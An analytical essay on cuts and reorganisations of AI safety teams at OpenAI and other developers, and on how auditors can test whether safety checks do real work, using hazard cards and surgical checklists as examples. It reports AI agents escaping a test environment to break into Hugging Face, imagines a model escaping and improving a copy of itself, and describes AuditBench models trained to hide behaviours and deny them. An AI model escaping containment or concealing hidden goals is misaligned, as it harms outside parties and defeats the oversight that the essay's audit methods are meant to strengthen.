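Most of the public record of cuts and mergers concerns OpenAI, perhaps because so many of its former employees have talked to journalists. It is therefore a poor guide to which developer has cut the most. But it is detailed enough for readers to ask what work stopped after each change, whether anyone had good reason to think that work was useless, and who took over the rest.

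### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to find out whether its most advanced models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. The company's Preparedness Framework sorts the results into levels of danger, the highest of which is "Critical".

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. According to the summary in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cyber, and OpenAI described this as streamlining before its stock market listing.

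"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The technology site Engadget then apologised for its first article. In the corrected version, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article.

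Both sides accept that different senior people now handle different subjects, and Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists and whether anything changed apart from its head. The disagreement may be about what "team" means. If a team is a group with its own head and staff, removing the head and dividing the work by subject could well have ended it, but if it is the people who do the work and share a boss somewhere above them, it survived.

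A less noticed but more important difference between the press accounts is who now handles cyber and biological threats. ETV Bharat reports that senior employees moved to other teams to do this work, while Constantin reports that the company gave the responsibility to senior staff within existing teams. If ETV Bharat is right, the biologist who knows last year's results is probably still running the tests. If Constantin is right, someone else may have taken them on as an extra duty.

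The change may also have been smaller than it looked from the headlines, because OpenAI had already divided the work among teams once. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that several teams shared the preparedness work, some focusing on capabilities, some on evaluations and some on safeguards. In early 2026 the company hired a new head of preparedness, at least its third, who had gone by August. OpenAI had moved the first, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring to become an intern on a healthcare project.

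Dividing the work by subject could mean that risks spanning two subjects are missed. Suppose the cyber leader finds that a new model can sometimes get out of a closed test environment, and the self-improvement leader finds that the model can run small training experiments unaided. Each result falls a little short of the level that would trigger extra safeguards. Together they mean that the model might escape and then improve a copy of itself, which neither leader has a test for. A central team would see both results. Jain receives both too, so the new arrangement could work just as well if she has time to consider them together.

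An auditor could settle most of the dispute with records that OpenAI probably has.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Staff lists and reporting lines from June and September 2026 | Whether the specialists moved with the work or other people inherited it |
| Project assignments for each specialist | How much of their time still goes to catastrophic risks |
| A log of tests on the last few models before and after the change, with dates and computing time | Whether any test stopped, shrank or started later |
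| A list of the decisions the head of preparedness used to make, with the name of whoever makes each one now | Whether any decision lost its owner |
| Minutes of the internal committee that reviews the results | Whether anyone combines findings from different subjects |
| Planning papers from before the change | Why managers made it, and whether they considered what might go wrong |

The list of decisions is probably the most useful of these, because an organisation can keep all its tests and employees and still have nobody whose job is to ask for a delay.

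The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, says the company confirmed the rating after further tests, the first time it had placed any model at that level. So about a week after the supposed disbanding, people were still running the tests and executives were acting on the results.

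That is good evidence that the work had not stopped, but it doesn't show that the reorganisation was harmless. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Almost any competent testers would notice such a capability, so a borderline result would be a harder test of the new arrangement.

Even if the Financial Times report was entirely accurate, OpenAI removed at most a central post and the coordination that went with it. The testing continued, and no public record shows what the coordination had achieved, so the episode does not show that the team was unproductive overhead.

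### The teams that closed before it

OpenAI's Superalignment team had four years to work out how to keep AI systems safe once they are far more intelligent than people. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the team. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

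The team never had 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, so nobody could have judged from its results whether it was worth that much. If researchers need 1,000 chips for an experiment and get 100, we learn very little about the experiment from their failure to produce a result.

Many people working on AI safety left OpenAI without any manager deciding that they were surplus or reviewing whether their work was useful. In Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had been working on the long-term dangers of very powerful AI and that only about 16 remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated way. Some who stayed had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. The count is one former employee's estimate, and he was a critic of the company.

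OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI that could do most valuable work better than people. In his farewell message, published by Obsolete, Brundage wrote that the team's economic researchers would move to the company's new chief economist, other members would join various teams, and some projects would pass to a new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

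A project that Brundage handed over in 2024 could therefore have belonged to three teams in about 16 months. An auditor could check which of the projects on his list are still running. If one continues under another name, somebody at the company presumably wants it. If it ended and nobody asked for the results, it may have been overhead, or it may have produced a warning after the people who would have listened had left.

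Press accounts differ on what Mission Alignment was for. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* describes it as apparently the successor to Superalignment, while Platformer says its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. If Platformer is right, much of the team's work may have been what Rae and Provan call social safety work, and closing it was a very different decision from closing a technical research team.

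### Shorter tests and automated reviews

A team can keep its name and all its staff while doing much less testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the description was unfair, but gave no figures.

Testing time can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. A team that works 48 weeks a year and tests four models, one after another, has 12 weeks for each. If the company starts releasing 16 models a year without hiring more testers, the team has three weeks for each. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In July 2026 its research chief, Mark Chen, said the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and the time between releases had fallen greatly.

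Better software might partly make up for fewer days of testing, but it helps less when an outside virologist has to read 200 long answers and decide which would work in a laboratory. To find out whether testing got worse, an auditor would need the list of tests for each model as well as the number of days.

OpenAI made a more definite cut in the same month, when it published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. It dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to do better in dangerous areas such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said he was happy overall to see the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

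Testing a fine-tuned model can reveal dangerous knowledge that ordinary tests miss. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still know a lot about them, and a thief who stole its weights could train the refusals away. OpenAI may have found that fine-tuning barely changed the scores, in which case the tests were expensive and added little information. It could have shown this by publishing the scores with and without fine-tuning for its last few models, but Obsolete mentions no such evidence.

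OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. If GPT-4.1 really was no more dangerous than earlier models, skipping the report avoided applying a rule where the risk was absent. In the same period, however, OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, in which it classified the tool as a frontier model. By that classification the report was needed, and it came too late for outsiders to object before the launch.

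Meta has tried to speed up reviews by automating them. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to have AI do up to 90 per cent of its privacy and social risk assessments for products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones.

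If most of the old reviews concerned trivial changes, Meta's reviewers had been spending a lot of time on unproductive overhead, and automation would free them for the serious cases. But if deciding which cases are trivial depends on the product team's own answers, the people who want to launch have a good deal of control over whether a human reviews their product.

### What companies added in 2026

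In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI announced some of the most expensive safety measures on the public record. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

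OpenAI also added more monitoring, using AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this raised the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20 per cent. Suppose those parts make up half of a training run that costs $500 million. The monitoring would then cost 0.2 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $50 million, which could employ 100 people for a year at $500,000 each, but it would not increase OpenAI's safety headcount.

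The pause shows that OpenAI can put safety ahead of its schedule at least some of the time, which a long record of signed release forms could not show. It doesn't show that the new monitoring works. Companies tend to add procedures after an accident whether or not those procedures would have prevented it, so an auditor should ask whether these monitors would have caught the July attack and what they have caught since. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the early results from Astra.

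OpenAI also brought in senior people. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots from human ratings, to its Safety and Security Committee. That committee can block a model's release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*. In October Madry, the first head of Preparedness, announced that he was returning. He had left the company in May to work on making AI more useful, and Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety now had to become a central priority. Neither he nor the company said what his formal post would be.

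David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in early October and wrote that AI companies were not being careful enough. Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

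Outsiders can't tell who is right about the firings. Neither side claims that the three posts were redundant, so the case isn't evidence that OpenAI had too many safety staff. The firings could still affect how well the remaining staff work. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups (the article also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). If that is true, OpenAI could find out less about its own mistakes even if it fills all three posts.

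In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, to put "embedded assessors" inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes some of the terms. Apollo Research, for example, is sending six people for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

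The arrangement is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restrictions may protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for assessors to learn about problems that OpenAI hasn't mentioned.

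In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Later that year, however, it agreed to give METR staff much the same access to its offices, internal tools and systems as its employees have, with exceptions such as the designs of its models.

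A pledge to pause is closer to reserve capacity than to overhead. It requires almost nothing of a company in an ordinary month and might never be used. Its whole value lies in the rare month when a model turns out to be dangerous and a rival is about to launch. Anthropic removed the pledge for exactly that situation. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That may have been correct, but the company was judging its own safeguards.

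### A central team or embedded staff?

OpenAI merged safety with research three weeks before the supposed end of the Preparedness team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

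Chen defended the merger by saying that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This is the best argument for embedding them. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may hear in the second week that they plan to reward it for finishing tasks by any means, and can talk them out of it. A separate team might not discover the resulting behaviour until week 30, when fixing it would delay the launch by months. Embedded staff can also change the model themselves.

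A central team can apply the same standard to every model and keep track of promises. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that details of the company's safety work were so scattered that the employee could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it.

A central team also needs fewer spare people. Suppose three product groups each need an extra tester in 10 per cent of weeks, at times unrelated to one another. If each group has its own safety staff, covering every such week takes three spare testers. One spare tester in a central team would be enough except when two or more groups need her at once, which happens in

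1 − 0.9³ − 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.028,

or about 3 per cent of weeks. So a company that splits up a central team and keeps the same number of people may lose reserve capacity without cutting a single post. The advantage disappears if a biologist can't do a cyber specialist's work, or if one incident creates an emergency for all three groups.

The most serious objection to embedding is that it may make safety teams less independent. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, notes that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the head of research. A reviewer who wants to delay a model may therefore have to persuade the executive responsible for building it. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem when they depended on the shuttle programme for funding. Chen may take safety very seriously, and the Safety and Security Committee can still refuse a release,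 but the committee can act only on warnings that reach it.

These arguments apply to different jobs. Engineers who change how a model behaves probably do better work next to the people training it. The case for a separate boss is much stronger for the few people who advise on whether to release the model, since their advice is most valuable when the developers don't want to hear it. OpenAI's merger put both groups under the head of research. No public study compares the two arrangements at AI developers, so this judgement is based on how the jobs work and on the history of other industries.

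### Competition, reorganisation or learning?

If competition explains a change, the change should save time or money and weaken protection for outsiders. If the company was simply reorganising, departments unrelated to safety should see similar changes. If the company was learning, the change should follow a specific discovery and address the problem it revealed.

| Change | Explanation that fits best | What would count against it |
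|---|---|---|
| Superalignment goes without its computing power and closes (2024) | Competition, as products needed the same chips | Records showing that the team never asked for more |
| AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment close (2024–26) | Reorganisation | Signs that executives ended projects because they slowed a launch |
| OpenAI tests models for less time (2025) | Competition | Logs showing that the same tests simply ran faster |
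| Meta automates risk reviews (2025) | Competition | A trial, before the switch, in which the AI system decided as well as human reviewers |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (February 2026) | Competition | A later decision to pause although a rival was close behind |
| OpenAI merges safety with research and removes the head of Preparedness (July 2026) | Reorganisation, under pressure from faster releases | Tests that stopped, or objections that no longer reached anyone |
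| OpenAI pauses training and adds monitoring (August 2026) | Learning | Plans from before July that already included both |

The evidence is strongest for the Anthropic pledge, because Anthropic itself cited other developers' behaviour as its reason. OpenAI's pause also has a fairly clear cause. It followed an attack and a worrying test result, and it addressed the stage of training where OpenAI thought its controls were weak. OpenAI paused despite strong competitive pressure. ETV Bharat reports that its annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, while Anthropic's had grown from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. If OpenAI had considered only its competition with Anthropic, it would probably have kept training.

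The merger of July 2026 is harder to explain. Wired reported it on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, so it can't have been a response to the attack. Other departments changed too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among those leaving, and one of its sources called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* describes how OpenAI also broke up its robotics team in the autumn and divided the staff between research and product groups. Gizmodo mocks the turnover of safety leaders at OpenAI but concedes that there is no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to launch products faster.

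Treating safety and robotics alike can have different consequences for each. OpenAI would lose money if its robots got worse, so it has a reason to notice and fix the problem, but it could go for years without noticing that its tests for biological weapons had got worse.

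## Which tests show whether a safety procedure does any work?

A developer's sales figures and accident records are unlikely to show that its tests for biological weapons risk have got worse, so somebody has to examine the tests directly. The same is true of release reviews and most other checks against rare harms. Before testing a check, it helps to work out what it would have to achieve to be worth the time and money it takes.

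### What a check is worth

The yearly value of a check is roughly

N × p × u × a × H − C.

N is the number of releases a year, p is the chance that a release has a serious defect, and u is the check's unique detection, the share of serious defects that only this check catches. H is the harm avoided when somebody acts on a finding, a is the chance that somebody does, and C is the yearly cost of the check, including any launches it delays for no good reason.

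Suppose a developer makes 20 releases a year and one in ten has a serious defect. People act on half of the findings, each of those actions avoids $50 million of harm, and the check costs $3 million. Its yearly value is then

20 × 0.1 × u × 0.5 × $50 million − $3 million = u × $50 million − $3 million,

so the check pays for itself if u is above 6 per cent.

Now suppose the developer already has a check that catches 80 per cent of serious defects, and the new check also catches 80 per cent when used alone. The table shows two ways the defects they catch could overlap, out of 100 serious defects.

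| | Both catch | Only the earlier check catches | Only the new check catches | Neither catches | Yearly value of the new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checks make unrelated mistakes | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | $5 million |
| The checks mostly miss the same things | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | −$1 million |

The new check catches 80 defects in both rows, so that total can't show whether the check is worth having. In the first row, it catches 16 of the 20 defects that the earlier check missed, which makes u 0.16. In the second, it catches only four of the 20, perhaps because both teams use the same questions and software. If nobody acts on the findings, a is zero and the developer loses the whole $3 million, however good the check is.

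The second row can also mislead managers. The two checks duplicate each other, so the developer would be $1 million a year better off dropping just one of them. But if one manager drops the first check while another drops the second, the company saves $6 million and loses findings worth $42 million, even if both managers did their sums correctly.

N and C are usually in the company's records, but estimates of p and H are often little better than guesses. The tests below mainly estimate u and a. The formula leaves out any effect a check has on how carefully other people work, and the value of having trained staff available in an emergency.

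### Following findings to decisions

The most direct way to estimate a is to see what people did about past findings. An auditor with access to the records lists every serious finding from the past two years, using the original reports instead of the team's selection of successes. For each one, she compares the launch plan from the day before the finding with what the company eventually did. She then checks whether other teams had already reported the same defect and whether engineers made the change described in the minutes.

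Suppose a safety check produced 40 findings in two years, and 20 of them, or half, led to a change. If other teams had already reported 15 of those 20 defects, the check may have affected only five decisions.

In *Should We Cut the Cards?*, Havinga and colleagues (2022) studied directly whether Take 5 hazard cards changed decisions on an Australian construction project where 30 to 40 people worked each day. After three months of observation, site managers enforced the cards for two weeks, then made them optional, then banned them, then made them optional again. Workers completed about 100 cards a month before enforcement, 101 a day during it, and about nine a day when the cards became optional.

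Workers on this site did change their plans, some by going back to the workshop for a different tool after seeing the job, and others because a colleague had commented. But the researchers never saw anyone change a plan while filling in a card or just afterwards. This is fairly convincing, because they noticed the other changes and so would probably have noticed one caused by a card. The only time workers said they had altered a site to match a card was after an accident, when investigators might read the card.

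Tracing can miss influence that leaves no record. An engineer who knows that a reviewer reads the raw transcripts may fix the testing software before the reviewer sees a problem. A clean result on a good test can also matter, if it leads managers to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

A check can also get undeserved credit, because managers whose product isn't ready may prefer to announce that safety testing needs more time. A reviewer can catch some of these cases by looking at the plan from the day before the finding, but only if someone had already written down that the launch would be late.

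### Planting faults

Tracing covers only the defects that a check found. To learn what the check misses, someone has to know where the defects are, and the easiest way to know is to plant some deliberately.

In a seeded-fault test of a release review, someone outside the review team chooses the kinds of defect that would matter most and plants examples in ordinary-looking material. She might cut a model's answers short in one batch of transcripts, or swap in a different model's results. The reviewers know that such tests happen, but not when. One senior manager knows about each planted fault and can step in before anyone relies on the false data.

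The tester records whether the reviewers notice the fault, how long they take and what happens next. If a reviewer notes the fault in a report that nobody reads, the check has detected it but the company has still failed the test. The tester can then run the same faults through the developer's other checks. The share of faults that only this check finds is an estimate of u.

In 2025 Anthropic asked teams to search a model for a planted hidden objective, but a test on one model can't show which kinds of fault a search tends to miss. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56 models, each planted with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users, opposing AI regulation or concealing a geopolitical loyalty.

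The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. The researchers then trained all four not to admit to the behaviour, using a stronger method for one model in each pair and a weaker method for the other.

An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what that model was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, at least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful additional tool, which had another AI model write varied passages for the model being tested to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

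The tool's usefulness depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. The agent using it succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs against models that had learned the fault from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared against models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. A developer that planted only the easier kind of fault would greatly overestimate its ability to find hidden behaviour.

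The study also shows why a check with a lower average score may be worth keeping. When the agent could read summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program, its overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. Yet it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. It did worse with Petri at identifying a hidden behaviour involving animal welfare, succeeding in 37 runs, compared with 60 without it. A manager who kept only the method with the better average would miss many of the deferential models.

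Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent didn't benefit because it used them too little, missed what mattered, or drew the wrong conclusion. People make the same mistakes, which is one reason to follow a planted fault all the way to the decision.

These success rates are hard to apply to a real audit. The agent knew there was something to find, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. Because every model had a hidden problem, the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. A more capable investigator might also do much better.

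A more general weakness of planted faults is that somebody has to think of them first. A review team that has caught 20 shortened transcripts may become very good at noticing them but remain just as likely as before to miss a problem that nobody at the company has imagined.

### Checking how the procedure is supposed to work

An auditor can sometimes learn a lot without planting anything, by asking how a procedure is meant to prevent harm. She writes the answer as a series of steps, notes what must be true for each step to happen, and checks the easiest step first. For example, if a review is supposed to inform the launch decision, comparing the dates on the review and the decision may show within five minutes that the review came too late.

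A procedure may still be useful if one of the steps leading to its intended benefit fails, because it may help in some other way. OpenAI's late safety report on Deep Research, for example, could still have helped outsiders find problems after the launch. The auditor therefore has to check the steps leading to every plausible benefit before judging a procedure useless.

Havinga and colleagues considered five possible benefits of the hazard cards: the cards might improve the plan for a job, make workers more alert, teach them about hazards, give managers useful data or show that the company was being careful.

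A card can improve the plan only if the worker fills it in after seeing the site and before starting the job. By far the most common practice was to fill it in earlier. One worker showed the researcher a whole booklet he had already completed, and cards with future dates lay around the canteen. Sometimes one person filled in the cards for a whole group while the others worked. This happened even though the workers had agreed to use the cards properly during the two weeks of enforcement and knew a researcher was watching.

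To measure alertness, the researchers counted behaviour such as testing equipment and keeping a lookout for a colleague, and found no difference between the period of heavy card use and the ban. As for teaching, the cards included a question about whether workers had the right tools but didn't specify which tools were right. Experienced workers thought the cards might help beginners, but said that they themselves had learned from mentors. Nobody in management systematically read the cards for data on hazards. The workers valued the cards as protection against blame, and one crew kept completing them during the ban for that reason.

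The paper concludes emphatically that the cards do not improve safety. Its evidence on planning is strong, but its measure of alertness was crude. Any behaviour that the observer saw more than 50 times went into a single top category, so an increase from 60 sightings to 90 would have looked like no change. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was also too short, and the site had too few beginners, to show whether the cards taught anybody anything. They included Rae and set out to test long-standing criticisms, so they may have been readier than most to accept a negative result.

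They also argue that this kind of card would cause the same problems at any company that used it. But supervisors at the mine in Papua New Guinea used similar cards to start a proper conversation about the job, which is some evidence against that. An auditor who finds a useless procedure in one team should probably look at a second team before recommending that the whole company drop it.

This kind of analysis is better at ruling procedures out than at proving that they work, because the benefit can be tiny even when every step is in place.

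### Taking a procedure away, or introducing it in stages

A company can measure a safety procedure's benefit by comparing work done with and without it. The surgical safety checklist is the best-known procedure tested this way, and it shows how easily such comparisons can go wrong.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and the number of sponges. The operating team confirms them aloud at three points during an operation. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist at hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

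Thousands of hospitals took up the checklist. In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

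The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The plausible range for its effect ran from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. That excludes anything close to the halving of deaths in the earlier study, but if the small drop was real and the checklist caused it, it prevented about 60 deaths in those three months. That would easily justify the small effort a checklist takes.

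One possible reason the effect was so much smaller than in the first study is that many teams in Ontario didn't really do the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but these were their own figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients with a complete checklist, although staff may have skipped it most often in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

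Hospitals in Colorado also reported that the surgical safety checklist was standard practice, but a survey suggested that they used it inconsistently. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) used trained staff to observe teams at ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short. An auditor at an AI developer should be as wary of a dashboard that shows 99 per cent of reviews complete as of the hospitals' reports.

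Preparation may also matter. The hospitals in the first study had a local project leader, support from management and feedback on their weaknesses. Ontario did not require formal team training, although nearly all of its hospitals ran some educational programme.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so any other improvement at those hospitals would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The teams also knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful. Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the room made no difference to the results, but the teams without one also knew they were being studied.

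How the checklist was supposed to work helps a little in choosing between these explanations. At one of the eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, which is what the checklist was meant to achieve. At another, teams were already taking all six of the measured safety steps with 94 per cent of patients. That rate didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The checklist also introduced team briefings, so better communication might explain the fall, but so might something unrelated to the checklist.

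Results from a single site are particularly unreliable. Of 101 Ontario hospitals that adopted the checklist, six then had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals at the usual threshold. Someone who looked at only one of the six might have concluded that the checklist worked. The title of a review of 25 checklist studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, fairly describes the wider evidence.

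A better design introduces the procedure to one team at a time, preferably in random order. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial.

| Month | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without | Without | Without |
| 2 | With | Without | Without |
| 3 | With | With | Without |
| 4 | With | With | With |

In months 2 and 3, only some teams have the procedure, so an improvement that affects every team at once, such as better testing software, won't look like an effect of the procedure. Managers are more willing to take part because every team has the procedure by the end. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* describes how researchers tested the surgical checklist this way at two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical units adopted it in random order.

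The same approach can measure what a second check adds to the first. Norway already required the surgical checklist when researchers added another set of checklists, for use before and after surgery, in three departments of one hospital. In *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, the departments began using them at different times, though not in random order. An AI developer could add a second review of test transcripts to one product group at a time, and count the serious defects that reached the launch meeting with and without it.

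To test an existing check, the company runs the schedule in reverse, removing the check from one team at a time. The trial has to count defects, so somebody must examine the releases thoroughly by another method. Counting accidents would be almost useless. With the figures from the start of this section and u at 0.16, there are five releases in three months, and the chance that removing the check leads to harm in that time is only about 4 per cent. A manager who drops the check for three months will probably see nothing go wrong, even though it is worth $5 million a year.

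People may also find other ways to do what a suspended procedure did. When the Australian site stopped using hazard cards, workers wrote more on other paperwork, such as permits. If an AI developer suspended its formal release review, worried engineers might ask the same reviewers for informal advice. The review would then seem to make little difference, because the reviewers would still be doing much of it informally. A short trial also can't show what happens after two years, when the people who knew how to do the review have left.

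### Rare disasters and checks that find nothing

Reviewers who catch all 30 defects planted by a tester may still miss many others. If their true miss rate is m, and each planted defect is an independent test, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)³⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when m is 9.5 per cent, so a team that misses nearly one defect in ten would still get a perfect score one time in 20.

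According to the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n after n tests without a failure. For 30 tests that is 10 per cent. To get the limit down to 1 per cent, the tester would need to plant 300 defects and see all of them caught. The defects would also have to be varied, because 30 shortened transcripts are closer to one test repeated 30 times.

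For catastrophes, estimating p is the more serious difficulty. With N, u, a and C as before, a check against a defect that would cause $100 billion of harm is worth $13 million a year after costs if one release in 10,000 has the defect, but loses $1.4 million a year if the rate is one in 100,000. No developer's records could distinguish between those two rates, so an auditor should ask to see the calculation for several values of p and be suspicious of a cut that makes sense for only one of them.

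A check that never finds anything may still be useful. In the original example, the valuable version of the new check finds a problem that the other checks miss in only 1.6 per cent of releases, or about once in three years. The chance that it finds none in 60 releases is 0.984⁶⁰, or 38 per cent. If it still catches planted faults, years without a discovery probably mean that there was little to find.

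A review may also deter carelessness among engineers. Planted faults can't measure this, because the engineers didn't make them. The company could instead pick some teams at random and tell them, before they start, that their next release will skip the usual review. A separate group would then examine every team's release equally closely. If the exempt teams' work had more defects, the review had been deterring carelessness. To avoid deceiving the teams, the company would have to tell them that some later check was coming, which might reduce the effect it wanted to measure.

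### When removal is too dangerous

A company can reasonably try removing a safety check if another check backs it up, problems show up quickly and the company can reverse any damage. Removing a reviewer who checks that a coding assistant doesn't delete files may meet these conditions in a small test with volunteers who have backups. Even then, the company should decide in advance what would make it stop the test.

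Such a trial is too dangerous when one failure could do irreversible harm, or when nobody would discover the failure until long afterward. A filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents is one example. The security protecting a model's weights is another, and a thief who heard about the trial could also time the theft to coincide with it.

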